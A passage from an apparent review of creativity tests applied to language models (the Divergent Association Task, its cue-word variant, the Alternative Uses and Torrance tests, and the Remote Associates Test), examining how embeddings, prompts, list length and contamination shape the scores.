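Nakajima and colleagues examined whether these scores are meaningful for models. They tested 15 models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 500 lists from each at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Claude models do not accept a temperature of 1.5, and the Llama 3.1 models gave unusable answers at that setting, so both have results only for the two lower temperatures. As the first section noted, no model family scored higher than lists that a program drew at random from WordNet. That comparison used SBERT, which embeds whole sentences.

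They conclude that the DAT is not a valid test of creativity in models. The random baseline alone is not enough to support this conclusion. Chen and Ding had already found that random nouns outscore most people too, and a test can still tell us something about people when a mechanical process outscores them. But a high score is possible without the memory search that people need. Schapiro and colleagues averaged 94.1 with a simple algorithm that chooses words by their embedding distances. A model might work similarly, or might have memorised a good list.

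The comparison was also uneven because Nakajima and colleagues told the models to avoid specialised vocabulary, while their program excluded only phrases, proper names and numerals. WordNet contains many technical and scientific nouns, so some of the program's advantage may have come from words the models were not allowed to use.

For their second baseline, Nakajima and colleagues used the request mentioned earlier to maximise the DAT score, which raised the average for most families. They attribute the rise to familiarity with the test. But the request, as they quote it, omits the ban on specialised vocabulary, so rarer words could account for some of the rise.

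Other changes to the prompt's wording affect the score. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by telling them to vary the etymology of their words, and lowered them by asking for words with opposite meanings. Opposites such as "light" and "darkness" occur in similar texts, so their embeddings are close.

### How the choice of embedding affects scores

Olson and colleagues used GloVe, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it across billions of web pages. A rare word's numbers are based on fewer examples, so they are less reliable and often place the word far from other words. A test-taker can therefore gain points by choosing obscure words.

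Chen and Ding measured how rare each word was by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its frequency. Scores rose with surprisal for both people's answers and randomly chosen nouns. After they adjusted for surprisal, GPT-4 still scored higher than the average person, but by a smaller margin.

SBERT represents unfamiliar words using smaller pieces that appeared more often in its training data. Nakajima and colleagues chose it because they found that its scores depended less on word rarity than GloVe's at every temperature. They assumed that a system trained to compare sentences also works for single words. The random baseline does well with either system, however, including in Chen and Ding's study, which scored random nouns with GloVe.

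Rankings usually stay similar when the embedding changes. Chen and Ding found that GloVe scores correlated 0.82 with scores from Word2Vec and 0.91 with scores from fastText, two similar systems. For the conditional version of the task, described below, Nakajima and colleagues found correlations between 0.87 and 0.96 among model rankings from GloVe, fastText and SBERT. Rankings from BERT, the model on which SBERT is based, did not correlate significantly with any of the three.

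Nakajima and colleagues suggest that BERT's results differ because its embeddings mostly point in a few directions. For example, adding 20 to every number in the earlier embeddings for "cat" (4, 3) and "treaty" (−3, 4) turns them into (24, 23) and (17, 24), and the distance between them drops from 1.00 to 0.02. When all distances are that small, slight irregularities can change the order.

### Adding a cue word

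To bring usefulness back into the test, Nakajima and colleagues designed the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT). The words must still differ from one another, but they must also relate to a given cue. The procedure has six steps:

1. The testers choose the cues, 539 common nouns from among the most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English.
2. They ask the model for ten nouns that are as different as possible "yet semantically associated with the following cue word". Each model writes one list per cue at each temperature.
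3. They compute novelty exactly as in the DAT, from the distances among the first seven valid words, and average it over the cues.
4. They compute the appropriateness of each word as 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)), and average it over the same seven words. A word at right angles to the cue scores 100, and a closer word scores more.
5. They compare the model's appropriateness scores with those of 500 lists of random nouns. To pass this gate, the model must have a higher average, and a t-test must give a probability below 0.001 for a gap that large arising by chance.
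6. They rank the models that pass by average novelty.

For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash listed words including "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "aggregate". These words differ in meaning, but each is clearly related to unity.

Smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash generally had the highest CDAT scores. Larger models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus, tended to stay closer to the cue and score lower on novelty. The pattern held across temperatures.

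Part of this trade-off follows from the formulas. Seven words that all point towards the cue must also point somewhat towards one another. If their average cosine with the cue is a, and a is not negative, the arrow formed by adding them has a length of at least 7a. The argument that limited the DAT to 116.7 then gives a lower limit:

maximum novelty = 116.7 × (1 − a²)

If the words in a list have an average cosine of 0.5 with the cue, the list's novelty score cannot exceed 87.5. At an average of 0.7, the limit is 59.5. Real lists may score well below these limits. Even so, a model that follows the cue more closely has a lower maximum novelty score, whatever its creative ability.

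### What the gate lets through

Every model passed the relevance gate at every temperature. Nakajima and colleagues take this as confirmation that the novelty scores now reflect creativity in context. But once a model has passed, its rank depends only on novelty, as in the DAT, no matter how closely its words relate to the cue. The finding that smaller models are more creative therefore means that the words in their lists were further apart in meaning and met a minimum standard of relevance.

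That standard is very low. With more than 500 responses, a model would pass if its average appropriateness were roughly 0.2 standard deviations above that of the random lists. At the middle temperature, even the model closest to failing, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 2.46 standard deviations above them, a gap that Nakajima and colleagues calculated they could detect with about nine responses. They chose a strict significance threshold of 0.001 to make the test harder to pass, but a statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter.

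The gate is also applied to the model's average, so it does not remove individual lists that ignore the cue. Suppose a model wrote lists as relevant as Gemini 2.0 Flash's for one cue in eight and random nouns for the rest. Its average appropriateness would be about 0.3 standard deviations above the random baseline, which would probably be enough to pass. Its novelty would be close to that of random nouns, so it would probably rank first.

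This weakness also matters for the study by Schapiro and colleagues, which uses the same gate with 50 cues and also takes average novelty as the CDAT score. Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum level of appropriateness is still an open question. They suggest that future testers could flag individual doubtful responses for people or a language model to check.

### Plotting both measures

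Besides the ranking, Nakajima and colleagues plot each model's average appropriateness against its average novelty. Random nouns mark the extreme of novelty, and lists from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, mark the opposite extreme. They asked GPT-4.1 nano for the ten words most closely associated with each cue.

They then draw the Pareto front, which connects the models that no other model beats on both measures. Both small and large models appear on it, and no family leads on both measures. The plot shows information that the single score leaves out, but choosing a best model still requires deciding how to weigh novelty against appropriateness.

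Nakajima and colleagues also drew a line between the two extremes and calculated how far above it each model on the front lay. This measure rewards a model for doing better than a simple exchange of relevance for novelty. The results differed slightly from the ranking and were mixed, with a slight edge for the larger models. The same lists can therefore favour small or large models, depending on how the evaluator summarises them.

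Comparing models with people could help decide which balance is best, but there is little human data. Eleven volunteers, nine of them native Dutch speakers, wrote 99 valid lists in English for 70 of the cues. Smaller models came closer to the volunteers' average novelty, while many larger models kept to the cue more strictly than the volunteers did. However, when two people answered the same cue, their novelty scores agreed no more than expected by chance, so the human average is an uncertain target.

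### Does alignment training cause the pattern?

Nakajima and colleagues suggest that size and training together lead larger models to choose safe, predictable words. This training includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and safety alignment, which teaches it to avoid harmful answers. As preliminary evidence, they note that raising the temperature did little to increase the novelty of Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, while the novelty of several smaller models rose more. If cautious sampling were the only cause of low novelty, a higher temperature should have helped the larger models too.

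They present this as an untested hypothesis. The models also differ in size, design and training data, and the smaller ones were instruction-tuned too. Another possibility is that larger models follow the prompt more closely. This would fit the findings of Zhuo and colleagues, in which larger models did better on the ordinary DAT, at least up to a point. Larger models would choose more distant words when the prompt required only distance. If it also required a link to the cue, they would choose words more closely linked to it and lose some distance.

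Comparing a model before and after tuning gives more direct evidence. Schapiro and colleagues did this for five models on the ordinary DAT. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of distinct words a model used across 40 lists from 296 to 97. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) made a similar comparison using ten answers to each of 200 factual questions. The untuned version of Qwen3-14B, an open model, gave about 9.3 distinguishable answers per question, and the tuned version gave about 3.6.

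In these experiments, tuning reduced diversity across repeated answers but did not bring the words within a DAT list closer together. Neither comparison measured distance within a list whose words must also fit a cue, which is what the hypothesis is about. Nakajima and colleagues propose testing it by giving tuned and untuned versions of the same model the same cues, under matched sampling settings, to see whether tuning makes the words more appropriate and less novel.

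## Alternative uses and the Torrance tests given to language models

Even the conditional version of the Divergent Association Task captures little of usefulness, because a list of nouns related to a cue word serves no purpose. Two older tests, the Alternative Uses Test and the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, require something closer to an idea, such as a new use for a brick or an improvement to a toy. Psychologists designed both for people, who have a few minutes, a limited memory and usually a single attempt. A language model can write hundreds of answers in that time, and anyone can run it again, so its scores may not mean the same thing as a person's.

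### The two tests

J. P. Guilford and his colleagues published the Alternative Uses Test in 1960. The test-taker sees the name of an everyday object and lists as many uses for it as possible. Researchers choose their own objects, wording and time limit. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) used answers from students who had two minutes for each object.

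The Torrance tests are a commercial product with fixed items, which the publisher keeps confidential. Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, describe the six activities of the verbal form using examples similar to the real ones:

| Activity | Example | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Ask about a picture of a dog looking at a front door | 25 |
| Guessing causes | Guess why the dog is there | 25 |
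| Guessing consequences | Guess what will happen next | 25 |
| Product improvement | Make a toy train more interesting | 32 |
| Unusual uses | Find uses for a paper clip | 50 |
| Just suppose | Imagine that all children became giants for one day a week | 27 |

An administrator reads out the instructions and times each activity. Scholastic Testing Service marks the booklets and converts the totals into percentile ranks using norms, the scores of a large reference group. Its 2016 norms for students beyond secondary school cover 2,718 people.

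The current verbal Torrance test gives scores for fluency, flexibility and originality, but not for elaboration, the fourth classic score. Several studies of language models report elaboration anyway, but the test's norms include no percentiles for it.

### Scoring six answers about a brick

Suppose someone lists six uses for a brick. The marker awards an originality point for each relevant use that fewer than 5 per cent of the norm group gave. The percentages below are invented.

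| Answer | Category | Share of norm group | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doorstop | Holding things in place | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| A paperweight | Holding things in place | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| A bookend | Holding things in place | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| A bed warmer, heated in the oven and wrapped in a towel | Heating | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Grind it up to colour paint | Raw material | 1% | 1 | 0 |
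| Envelope Tuesday cloud | Not relevant | – | – | – |

Fluency is 5, because the last answer makes no sense and does not count. Flexibility is 3, the number of categories. Originality is 2. Elaboration is also 2, with one point for each detail added to the basic idea of a bed warmer.

Many researchers have judges rate each use for originality, usually from 1 to 5, and then average the ratings. Adding a common use, such as building a wall, would probably lower this average but would leave the originality total unchanged. Long lists therefore tend to do well on totals but may do badly on averages.

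### Why researchers use these tests on models

The tests have long been used with people. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*, cite research showing that the Torrance tests give consistent results across markers and repeat sittings. The norms also let researchers compare a score with those of thousands of students, which few newer tests allow. The tasks are open-ended, so a test-taker can earn credit for an idea the test's designers never thought of. Torrance markers accept only relevant answers, which sets a minimum standard of usefulness.

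Short lists also make it easier to compare the ideas of models and people without measuring their style. Wenger and Kenett (2025) chose structured tests over stories for this reason in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They checked their results against human answers collected before chatbots became common. Those older answers are valuable because online volunteers may now ask a chatbot to write theirs.

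### The first results, from 2022 to 2024

Stevenson and colleagues tested GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. They first looked for the model version, prompt wording and settings that produced its best answers, then ran it 144 times, asking for uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. They compared its answers with those of 42 psychology students in Amsterdam. Two trained judges rated every use for originality, utility and surprise without knowing whether a person or GPT-3 had produced it.

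The students' uses were more original and slightly more surprising, while GPT-3's were more useful. The gap in usefulness was about three times the gap in originality. One student suggested using a tin can "As a reminder of Andy Warhol", whereas a typical GPT-3 list included a herb garden, a wind chime and a night light. In both groups, the more original uses tended to be less useful, with correlations of about −0.6. The students scored higher on originality and surprise even though they received only minimal instructions. Stevenson and colleagues warn that translating the students' answers from Dutch may have lost some subtleties.

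A year later, Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4 the verbal Torrance test eight times, starting a new session for each attempt. Their control group was 24 students from business courses. Research assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand so that the markers could not tell them from the students' booklets. The average percentile ranks were:

| Score | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 99 | 61 |
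| Flexibility | 97 | 57 |
| Originality | 99 | 59 |

All eight attempts reached the top 1 per cent for both fluency and originality. The students' scores varied far more. Some students also reached the top 1 per cent, according to the University of Montana's *AI Tests Into Top 1% for Original Creative Thinking* (2023).

The students had a time limit, while GPT-4 had only the test's limit on the number of answers. This difference probably raised GPT-4's originality score as well as its fluency score. The maximum originality score in each activity equals the maximum number of answers, so giving more answers creates more chances to earn points. Quantity does not explain the whole advantage, because in the "just suppose" activity the markers judged 95 per cent of GPT-4's answers original, compared with 24 per cent of the students'.

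Zhao and colleagues thought that a handful of questions was too few to compare models reliably. They adapted seven verbal tasks: unusual uses, consequences, just suppose, situations, common problems, improvements and imaginative stories. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions for each task, and people checked them. Six models, including GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, answered all 700 questions, and GPT-4 scored their answers on all four Torrance measures.

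The models generally did best on elaboration and worst on originality. These averages come from 700 questions, so they are less sensitive to luck than scores from eight attempts at a six-part test. But the new questions had no human norms, so originality depended on how unusual GPT-4 rated an answer, rather than how rare it was among people's answers. Some scores were also too close to the maximum to separate the models. On the common-problem task, five of the six models averaged at least 4.88 out of 5 for fluency.

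### Results from newer models

The models in those studies are now several generations old. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models from early 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on alternative uses. They asked for 100 uses at a time, scored originality with an automated system and compared the scores with those of 151 people. The models' average percentiles ranged from 66 for Gemini Pro to 78 for GPT-4o, so all of them did better than the average person. Only 3 of 1,061 results, or 0.28 per cent, reached the top tenth of human scores.

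Originality was not significantly higher than in a 2023 study of GPT-4. The newer average was higher (3.67 against 3.22), but the comparison covered only five objects (p = 0.059), which is too little evidence to conclude that progress had stopped.

For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues collected uses for a plastic bottle from 12 models in December 2025. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times, giving 12,000 lists. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average originality, 4.06 out of 5 on a similar automated scale.

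### Fluency depends on how much a model writes by default

Gemini 3 Pro also gave the fewest ideas, about 14 per list, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150. A ranking by fluency would put the model with the most original ideas last. The prompts did not request a particular number, and Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the counts reflect how much the models write by default, not how many ideas they could produce on request.

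In the same study, differences between models accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in fluency, and differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for another 34 per cent. The wording of the prompt explained only 4 per cent, but none of the wordings specified how many ideas to give. An evaluator who asks for ten uses, or limits the length of the output, can largely determine the fluency score in advance.

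A person with two minutes has to think faster or more persistently to write a longer list, but a model may write one just because its developer trained it to give thorough answers. A shorter list can even contain better ideas. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 gave about 30 ideas per list and the ordinary version gave 48, but the reasoning version's ideas were slightly more original on average.

### Elaboration depends on the prompt

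People usually give short answers in these tests. In the human data used by *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026), the median answer was three words long for a shoe and four for a key. Gemini 3 Pro's ideas for a plastic bottle averaged 125 characters, or roughly 20 words.

An instruction can easily remove this difference. The prompt in *CreativityPrism* (2025) requires each use to be five words long, with no adjectives, so elaboration scores would mostly show whether a model followed the rules.

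Wenger and Kenett found that examples in the prompt affected the length of answers. Their first prompt illustrated the format with short phrases such as "fly a kite", and the models' answers were longer than people's. When they removed the examples and said that single words were acceptable, the lengths became similar.

The change also lowered the models' originality, which Wenger and Kenett measured as semantic distance from the object. Under the first prompt, the models averaged 0.744 and people 0.696. Under the last, the models averaged 0.711, which cut their lead by about two-thirds. Automated systems that imitate human ratings also tend to give longer answers higher scores. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between an idea's length and its originality score.

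### Originality depends on whose answers count as common

A norm group of students shows only which ideas are rare among students. A model learns from a far wider range of writing than students read, including craft guides and lists of household tips. It may repeat a standard suggestion from these and earn an originality point because few students have read it. In Boden's terms, the answer would not be new to the world or to the model.

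The tests may also have been in the models' training data. When Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 remote-associates items and well-known insight puzzles, some answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals. Guzik and colleagues chose the Torrance tests partly because the confidential items were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. This makes memorised answers to those exact questions less likely, but similar questions and answers are widely available, and the Torrance unusual-uses activity is essentially the Alternative Uses Test with a different object.

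Nothing prevents answers to the Alternative Uses Test from appearing in a model's training data. Wenger and Kenett warn that models may have trained on the public sets of human answers that the researchers used as a check. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta suggest that the test's popularity may explain why models scored higher and more consistently on it than on the Divergent Association Task, but they did not test this explanation. A study could do so by comparing models' scores on familiar test objects, such as bricks and forks, with their scores on objects that have never appeared in a published test.

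A model's originality also depends on the prompt. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta asked the same models for practical uses and, separately, for creative uses that could be silly or unrealistic. GPT-4o's average percentile rose from 61 with the practical prompt to 78 with the creative one. In the plastic-bottle study, the wording of the prompt explained 36 per cent of the variation in originality, and the choice of model explained 41 per cent. A percentile rank is therefore hard to interpret unless people and models had comparable instructions.

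Human norms also don't show how similar models' answers are to each other, so an idea that is rare among people may be one that most models suggest. Wenger and Kenett compared seven models from different developers with 102 people. The models' originality on alternative uses was slightly higher than people's, but the average semantic distance between two models' lists for the same object was 0.459, versus 0.738 for two people's lists.

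Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, developed a score for how far an answer extends the range of ideas in a pool of answers. An answer scores high if it is far from any large group of similar answers, as grinding a brick into dye is, or if it falls between groups, as playing "extreme Jenga" with bricks does. They pooled people's lists of uses for a brick or a knife with lists from GPT-5-mini, and the human lists extended the range much further than the model's did.

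Human lists with higher automated originality scores tended to extend the range further. Among GPT-5-mini's lists, the relationship was slightly negative. Moon and colleagues then repeated the analysis for bricks with one list from each of 66 models and found no relationship. A model can thus score well for originality even when other models would have suggested everything on its list.

### Flexibility depends on how categories are drawn

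Stevenson and colleagues had one judge per object sort the uses into predefined categories, and a use could belong to more than one. They then divided the number of categories by the number of uses. The score therefore depends on judgments such as whether a doorstop and a paperweight belong to the same category. The five valid uses for a brick in the earlier example fall into three categories, so they would score 3/5, or 0.6. If the judge treated weights and supports as separate categories, the same list would score 4/5, or 0.8.

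The students had higher average flexibility than GPT-3 on uses for a tin can. GPT-3's score may partly reflect the researchers' settings, which included penalties for repeating words. Such penalties may push a model towards new categories.

Dividing a flexibility score by the number of uses can change the result of a comparison. GPT-4 gave significantly more answers than the students on every Torrance activity, but Guzik and colleagues found no significant difference in flexibility on guessing causes, guessing consequences and improving a product. GPT-4's extra answers seem to have added few new categories. Under Stevenson and colleagues' ratio, it would probably have scored below the students on these three activities.

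The ratio has its own bias, because long lists eventually run out of new categories. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) instead uses the effective number of categories, which gives little weight to categories with few ideas. One common formula is:

effective number = exp( −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) )

Each p is the share of ideas in one category. Suppose a list has eight gardening ideas, one toy and one lamp. It covers three categories, but the effective number of categories is only about 1.9 because most of the ideas are about gardening. Three equally common categories would give 3, however long the list.

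Automated sorting makes large studies possible, but the categories become cruder. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used 105 keywords to sort ideas into ten themes, with "planter" indicating gardening and "raft" indicating survival. An idea that contained both words went into whichever theme the program checked first, so it could not be classified as a combination of the two.

### Which scores researchers keep

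Researchers disagree about which of the four scores suit models. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Discussion*, report all four but rely on originality and elaboration. They give less weight to fluency and flexibility because models can easily produce many answers. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, drop fluency and elaboration because changes in sampling can easily alter the number of ideas and the length of the output. They keep originality and flexibility, which they estimate by sampling ten possible next steps in a solution and measuring how evenly the steps spread across different meanings.

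Both groups have good reasons to distrust fluency. Tan and colleagues have the stronger case on elaboration, because one line in a prompt can fix the length of every answer. Lu, Chen and colleagues are right that a long list can inflate a simple count of categories, but using a ratio or an effective number instead removes much of that inflation.

Researchers can also replace some of the Torrance scores. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) follows Stevenson and colleagues in rating uses for originality, surprise and utility. The utility ratings record how well a use would work, which Torrance markers do not, although they do check whether an answer is relevant.

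### One test-taker or many?

A person normally takes a test once, whereas a model's score may come from a single run, the average of many runs or the best of them. Guzik and colleagues treated eight attempts by GPT-4 as eight test-takers and compared them with 24 students. Their significance tests show that GPT-4 at its default settings differed from those students. More attempts would have measured GPT-4 more precisely but would not have shown how other models perform.

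A single run can be misleading. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that repeated runs accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in originality. They recommend at least 50 runs to capture a model's full range, including its rare best answers. Using several prompts also matters. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models with a prompt that described it as the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh with other prompts.

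Averages also hide differences among people. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students on the alternative uses task. GPT-4o was more original than the less creative students and less original than the more creative ones, as expected of any test-taker near the class average. Its scores also varied less than the students'. Domanti and colleagues list earlier comparisons with conflicting results. In one, 100 people and six chatbots had similar averages, but 9 per cent of the people outscored the chatbots.

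The length of the lists may help explain why models rarely reach the top human scores. The 1,061 results in Haase, Hanel and Pokutta's study must each represent a whole list, because the models wrote up to 100 uses at a time. Averages of long lists vary less than averages of short ones. Suppose the originality of individual uses has the same mean for people and models, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the uses are independent, the standard deviation is 0.4 for averages of four uses and 0.08 for averages of 100.

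In this example, a person's four-use list is in the top tenth if it averages at least 0.51 above the mean. A model's 100-use list would almost never reach that average, which is more than six standard deviations above the mean for lists of that length, even though the model's individual ideas are assumed to be just as good as people's. Averaging could therefore account for some of the shortage of top scores that Haase, Hanel and Pokutta found. Comparing lists of equal length would show how much.

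Choosing the best of many runs has the opposite effect. If each list independently has a 0.28 per cent chance of reaching the human top tenth, a user who generates 1,000 lists has about a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. A person with a single attempt cannot compete with that, although the user would still have to find the best list among the thousand.

Studies of diversity also have to choose a unit of analysis. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* draws a random sample of people and then takes one answer from each, so that people who wrote longer lists don't count more. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, treated each of 68 models as one individual and collected one list per object. The average distance between lists from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 for models released in early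 2023 to below 0.40 for those released by July 2026.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses 25 measures of content and form and reaches a different conclusion: between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more similar to one another but not to other models' answers. Detecting the increase in similarity within a model requires more than one list per model. Patel and colleagues also did not control for answer length, and in Wenger and Kenett's experiments the prompt that produced the longest answers also produced the most similar ones.

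## Remote associates and chains of association

The Alternative Uses Test rewards answers that few people give, whereas the Remote Associates Test gives a point only for the word in its answer key. The Remote Associates Test grew out of a theory about how creative people's memories are organised.

### Mednick's theory

Mednick (1962), in *The associative basis of the creative process*, proposed that creative thinking joins ideas that are normally far apart, and that the more remote the ideas are from one another, the more creative the result. Scientific American's *The Controlled Chaos of Creativity* quotes his definition, the "forming of associative elements into new combinations" that meet specific requirements or are useful in some way. His definition therefore includes both novelty and usefulness.

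Mednick explained differences between people by their associative hierarchies, meaning the words a person connects with a given word, ordered by the strength of the connection. Given the word "table", someone with a steep hierarchy might think of "chair" 80 per cent of the time and of "leg" and "food" 5 per cent each. Someone with a flat hierarchy might think of "chair" 30 per cent of the time and of "leg" and "food" 20 per cent each. As Beaty, Silvia and Nusbaum (2014) describe the theory, people with steep hierarchies give common associations first and soon run out, while people with flat ones keep producing remote associations.

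Mednick allowed that someone with a steep hierarchy could still be creative if their favourite associations were unusual in the population. Schapiro and colleagues compare GPT-5.4 to such a person because it wrote "quasar" in nearly every list of unrelated words.

Later experiments cast doubt on Mednick's idea that creative people have flatter associative hierarchies. Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, asked people for a continuous stream of associations. More creative people produced more associations, and more uncommon ones, but their hierarchies were no flatter. Benedek and Neubauer suggest that creative people's memories are organised like other people's, but that they search them more effectively. *Creative thinking from an information processing perspective* (2011) measured how much faster people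 recognised a word after seeing a related one. Creative people gained less from the related word whether the association was strong or weak, which did not support Mednick's theory either. The Remote Associates Test could still be useful if the theory behind it is wrong, but it would then need other evidence to support it.

### How an item works

Each item has three cue words, and the test-taker has to find a fourth that links them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese", as in cottage cheese, Swiss cheese and cheesecake. The answer can come before or after a cue.

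The most obvious associations often don't help. *A Spiking Neuron Model of Word Associations for the Remote Associates Test* gives the example of "fish", "mine" and "rush", which commonly suggest "water", "coal" and "hour". "Gold" is a less frequent associate of each cue, but it fits all three. In other items, the words may be linked by meaning, as water and ice are.

In 2003, Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman published norms for 144 compound-word items, recording how many people solve each one. Many studies of language models draw on their set. *Analysis of English free association network reveals mechanisms of efficient solution* (2020) lists such figures for 138 items with a limit of 15 seconds. The easiest answer is "cheese", which 96 per cent of people find, while 63 per cent find "gold". Only 18 per cent find "road", which links "test", "runner" and "map".

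### Fit without novelty

Marking with an answer key is quick and needs no judges or embeddings, but a new answer earns no credit. Everyone with a perfect score has given the same answers, which the test's designers already knew. In Boden's terms, a correct answer can be new to the person who finds it but not to the world.

A good answer can lose a point for differing from the key. One item in the 2020 list has the cues "high", "district" and "house", and its answer is "school", but "court" works equally well, as in high court, district court and courthouse.

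The Divergent Association Task has the opposite weakness, since random nouns score well on it but would almost never be correct answers to a remote associates item. Neither test measures whether someone can produce an idea that is both new and fitting.

### Creativity or intelligence?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what the test measures in people. Lee, Huggins and Therriault titled their 2014 paper *A measure of creativity or intelligence?* The case for intelligence is that the test requires vocabulary and the ability to hold a candidate word in mind while checking it against three cues. Someone who has never heard of cottage cheese, for example, is at a disadvantage.

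Scores on such tasks can also be only weakly related to divergent thinking. Among Olson and colleagues' undergraduates, finding good linking words was almost unrelated to thinking of original uses. That would be a problem if both tests measured a single creative ability, but not if creative work needs two separate abilities. Intelligence complicates the interpretation of divergent tests too. Schapiro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which scores on divergent tests correlated with general intelligence at up to 0.37.

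### How models have scored

Early chatbots did poorly. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave 22 items to GPT-3.5 on four occasions in the summer of 2023. It solved between 9 and 45 per cent of them. GPT-4 solved 50 per cent in one session and 59 per cent in another.

Speed marked more strictly than the answer key requires, giving no credit for a correct word with a wrong explanation. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "bank" for "river", "note" and "account", but explained it as "riverbank, notebook, and bank account". GPT-3.5 made ten such errors in one sitting, so marking by the key alone could have raised that score by as much as 45 percentage points. The explanation is useful evidence because it can reveal a lucky guess or a remembered answer, but a model may also find the right word and then describe the link badly.

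Schapiro and colleagues tested models on 30 items from Bowden and Jung-Beeman's set and graded only the answer word. GPT-3.5 scored 80 per cent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored 93.3 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 96.7 per cent, so the leading models differed by one item. The researchers also found that scores mostly track general capability.

Scores also depend on which items are used. GPT-4.1-mini scored 80 per cent on those 30 items but 48 per cent on the 212 used in *CREATE* (2026), a paper about chains of facts that also tried several older tests. GPT-5-mini fell less, from 96.7 to 86 per cent. *CREATE* describes the test as saturated for frontier models, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart.

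New puzzles leave models more room to improve. Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026), in a separate paper also called *CREATE*, built 155 items with the help of a Gemini model, then filtered them and checked them by hand. One item has the cues "grasshopper", "sidecar" and "screwdriver", which are all cocktails. Given the words, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.9 per cent of the items and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 63.2 per cent.

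Yang and colleagues designed the puzzles mainly for pictures, and people attempted only the picture version. On a subset of 80 puzzles, people solved 22.8 per cent on average within three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5 per cent, and no other model solved more than 12.5 per cent. With words instead of pictures, Opus solved 90 per cent of the same puzzles. Much of the difficulty lay in working out which word each picture stood for. But even when models correctly named all three words from the pictures, they found the link only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when they received the same words as text.

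### Published answers

Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have reused fixed sets of items for more than five decades. The answers appear in journal articles, often in the same table as the cues. The cheese item is a common example, and both Schapiro and colleagues and the *CREATE* paper on chains of facts print it with its solution. A model trained on such papers may recall an answer without making any association. GPT-3 sometimes seemed to do this in the 2022 study described in the previous section.

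Speed considered contamination a minor concern, partly because many of the tests in the study are hard to find. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did no better on insight puzzles they labeled as previously seen. This is weak evidence against contamination, since a model can't reliably identify what was in its training text.

Even if the answers were kept private, language models would still have an advantage on compound-word items. They learn which words tend to occur together, and "cottage cheese" and "Swiss cheese" are ordinary phrases, so these items are close to what a model learns in training even if it has never seen the puzzle. Most links in Yang and colleagues' puzzles are of another type, such as membership of a category. The lower scores on these puzzles could reflect the lack of a published key, the different type of link or greater difficulty. Newly written compound-word items of known difficulty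 would help separate these explanations.

### Misleading cues

Some puzzles are designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the connecting wall from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four. Suppose a wall includes "hammer", "saw", "chisel" and "pliers", along with "grasshopper", "sidecar", "mojito" and "screwdriver". The screwdriver looks like a fifth tool, but the cocktails are one short without it, so solvers have to give up a valid association.

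*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used a dataset of these walls to study the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea keeps someone from finding a better one. It concluded that the models of the time showed this effect. More recent models can still fixate this way on pictures. Shown a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw, one model in Yang and colleagues' study answered "Denmark" instead of "pastry". About 23 per cent of the models' wrong answers described what the photographs literally showed, compared with 9 per cent of people's. People gave up on 37.5 per cent of the puzzles, while the models always answered.

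### Chains of association

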